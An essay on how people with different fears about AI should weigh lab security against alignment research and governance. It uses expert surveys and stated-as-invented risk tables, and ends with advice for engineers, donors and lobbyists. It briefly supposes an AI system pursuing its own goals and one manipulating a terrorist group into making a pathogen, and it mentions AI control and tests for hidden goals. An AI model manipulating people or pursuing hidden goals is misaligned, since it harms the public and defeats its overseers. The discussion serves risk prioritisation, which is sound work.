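Experts don't agree on a single main danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power among the most important risks. They thought 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030.

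The study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. A person who wants to prevent such disasters has good reason to worry about misuse, and therefore about theft. Someone concerned only with human extinction may worry more about the first developer than about thieves. Some people in AI safety expect any extinction to come from an AI system pursuing its own goals. They think this would probably happen on the largest computing clusters, long before a thief with a few chips could run a system that dangerous.

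Others reply that an AI system with limited power could manipulate a terrorist group into making a pathogen. Misuse and misalignment would then be parts of the same danger. The more someone expects such combinations, the less sense it makes for them to rank security only by the harm that human thieves intend.

### Does a thief need more than the weights?

Limits on chips offer almost no protection against someone who steals a model to make a biological weapon, because the thief no longer needs the model after getting workable instructions for making a pathogen from it. Someone worried about such weapons should therefore rank the security of model weights higher.

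A state trying to overtake the leader in AI research needs many more chips, whether it steals weights or training methods. Export controls on chips can therefore provide some of the same protection against a rival state as lab security. The better those controls work, the less the next improvement in security adds.

### How dangerous is concentrated power?

People who fear concentrated power can rank security higher or lower because of it. A secure lab keeps its lead for longer, which could concentrate power in that lab, but weak security could let an intruder seize power instead.

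80,000 Hours points out that treaties also need security experts, because the equipment that checks what countries are training must resist tampering. Someone who fears a dominant actor may therefore want more of these experts working on verification, even if they don't want stronger security at the leading lab.

### How four worldviews rank the options

A simple model shows how these assumptions change the ranking of security, alignment and governance. The table gives invented figures for how much of each danger the same extra effort would remove.

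| Extra effort on | Misaligned model at the leading lab | Misuse by others | Domination by one actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab security | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Alignment research | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Governance | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Security does most against misuse because it keeps models from thieves. Alignment does most against misalignment, while governance helps a little with everything. The benefit of each option, in percentage points of risk, is

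*Σ (chance of each danger × share of it removed)*

The next table applies this to four people with different fears. Two of them also differ in one assumption about security. The person who trusts the leader expects security to remove 3% of the danger from misalignment, because the leader will use the extra time well. The person who fears a dominant actor expects security to increase the danger of domination by 1%.

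| Worldview | Chance of misalignment, misuse and domination | Benefit of security | Benefit of alignment | Benefit of governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects misalignment at the leading lab | 30%, 3%, 3% | 0.48 | 1.23 | 0.75 |
| Fears misuse by terrorists or states | 3%, 20%, 3% | 1.23 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Trusts the leader to use its lead well | 15%, 10%, 3% | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Fears one dominant actor | 5%, 5%, 20% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

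Someone who expects misalignment at the leading lab should put alignment first and security last. But if they think the model will be misaligned whatever researchers do, more alignment research can't help much. Cutting its effect on misalignment from 4% to 1% lowers its benefit to 0.33. Governance then comes first, since it might stop the lab from building the model, and security comes second. Someone who expects misalignment should change their mind if a very capable model kept behaving well through serious attempts to expose hidden goals. If their estimate of misalignment fell from 30% to below 5%, security would rank above alignment.

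For someone worried about misuse, security's rank depends on who the attacker is. Security ranks first if the danger is a state that could steal a model before anyone publishes an equally capable one. A terrorist group is less able to steal from a well-defended lab and may wait for an open-weight model instead. If security therefore removes only 1% of the misuse danger, its benefit falls to 0.23, behind alignment and governance. It must remove more than 2.6% to stay first. The best evidence would be how long dangerous abilities stay out of open-weight models, since a gap of a year would favour security and one of a few weeks would favour governance.

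The person who trusts the leader should put security first, but not by much. If the leader used none of its extra time for safety, security would remove 1% of the misalignment danger, as in the first table, and its benefit would be 0.75, almost level with alignment. If better security made winning more valuable, and the leader raced harder and *increased* that danger by 1%, the benefit would drop to 0.45 and security would come last. This person should watch what a lab does the next time it has a clear lead. Their view would be supported if the lab delayed for several months and moved its computing power to safety work. Using the lead to release stronger models sooner would count against it.

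Someone who fears one dominant actor should put governance first, unless they expect that actor to be a foreign state that gains control by stealing a model. In that case, security might remove 3% of the danger of domination instead of adding to it, and its benefit would rise to 0.95, ahead of governance at 0.80. If they fear the leading lab itself, independent inspectors with real access would strengthen the case for security. If the inspectors removed the extra danger of domination that security creates, security's benefit would rise to 0.35, ahead of alignment.

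The reasons the order changes matter more than the exact figures. Someone with several of these fears can average the benefits, weighting each worldview as they think it deserves. With equal weights, security scores about 0.73, governance 0.67 and alignment 0.63, which are too close to justify ignoring any of the three.

### What should a security engineer do?

An experienced security engineer should usually stay in security. On the figures above, someone who expects misalignment should think alignment work does about two and a half times as much good as security work. But an engineer who is five times as productive in security as in alignment would still do more good in security. 80,000 Hours says security engineers can learn what they need about AI more easily than AI researchers can learn security.

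The engineer's worldview should instead affect which security job they choose. Someone worried about misalignment could work on AI control, while someone worried about theft could join a frontier lab or a company developing SL5 security. An engineer who fears concentrated power could work on treaty verification or independent audits. 80,000 Hours reports that shortages are worst in infrastructure security, verification and hardware.

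A security engineer may add more by working outside the labs if a lab could easily hire someone equally good. But engineers at small organisations often have few colleagues who understand security, and what they build may go unused. An engineer inside a lab can push for changes that outsiders can't make. For example, Hobbhahn suggests that security teams should get new models about three months before customers, so the teams can use the models to find weaknesses in the lab's own systems.

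This advice doesn't apply to beginners. A beginner who could also do well in grantmaking or technical governance should probably look at those first, since security employers mainly want experience. Someone with unusual talent for hardware or cryptography might reasonably start with security instead.

### What should a donor fund?

A donor's best choice depends partly on how much they can give. For budgets under $10 million over two years, O'Brien and colleagues recommend independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI, and environments for studying how AI agents interact. A small donor who specifically wants to support security could fund shared resources, because Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the field still lacks common tools, assessment protocols and incident response procedures.

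Larger donors can take on harder problems. Gekker and colleagues report that experts ranked confidential computing, hardware that protects models and data while a chip is using them, fourth in importance among AI security projects. A tamper-resistant module for storing weights ranked eighth. Neither was among the six most cost-effective projects, which suggests that a small grant for either might achieve little.

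Brundage recommends funding confidential computing because existing versions did not work at the scale of frontier models and had not been tested enough against serious attackers. Brundage also recommends free, well-documented designs that let staff use and adapt a model without being able to copy it. Several labs could use the same design, so each would save some of the cost of developing its own. Funding such a design is therefore a good choice for a donor who doubts that any one lab will build SL5.

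Because skilled people are scarce, a donor could pay part of a grant at the start and the rest once the project has hired a strong team. Someone who expects misalignment at the leading lab should still give first to alignment or AI control, unless a security project is unusually promising.

### What should a lobbyist ask for?

Security should rank higher for a lobbyist than it does on average, because people who disagree about other AI policies can support it. In 80,000 Hours' collection of interviews, the policy expert Tantum Collins called it a rare AI issue that unifies everyone. Even people who disagree about whether to race China often agree that labs should make their models harder to steal. The lobbyist also doesn't have to choose between security and governance, because one bill can cover both.

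Better sharing of information about threats and incidents may be easier to start with than a national deterrence strategy, which would need support from much of the government. Gekker and colleagues ranked such sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and it would help people with all four worldviews. If the shared information covered both stolen weights and misbehaving models, governments would see which danger was growing faster.

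To promote technical measures, a lobbyist could ask for tax credits for companies that develop confidential computing, or for government contracts that favour suppliers who use it. Brundage suggests both. These policies would strengthen security without requiring labs to run their networks in a particular way.

The lobbyist's other requests should depend on what they fear. Someone who trusts the leader could ask for SL4 at labs that can automate AI research and a rule requiring those labs to spend time on safety. Someone who expects misalignment should make independent tests and limits on training the main request, and add security if doing so would lose few votes. Someone worried about concentrated power should support stricter security only if the same law gives outside inspectors access to the lab.
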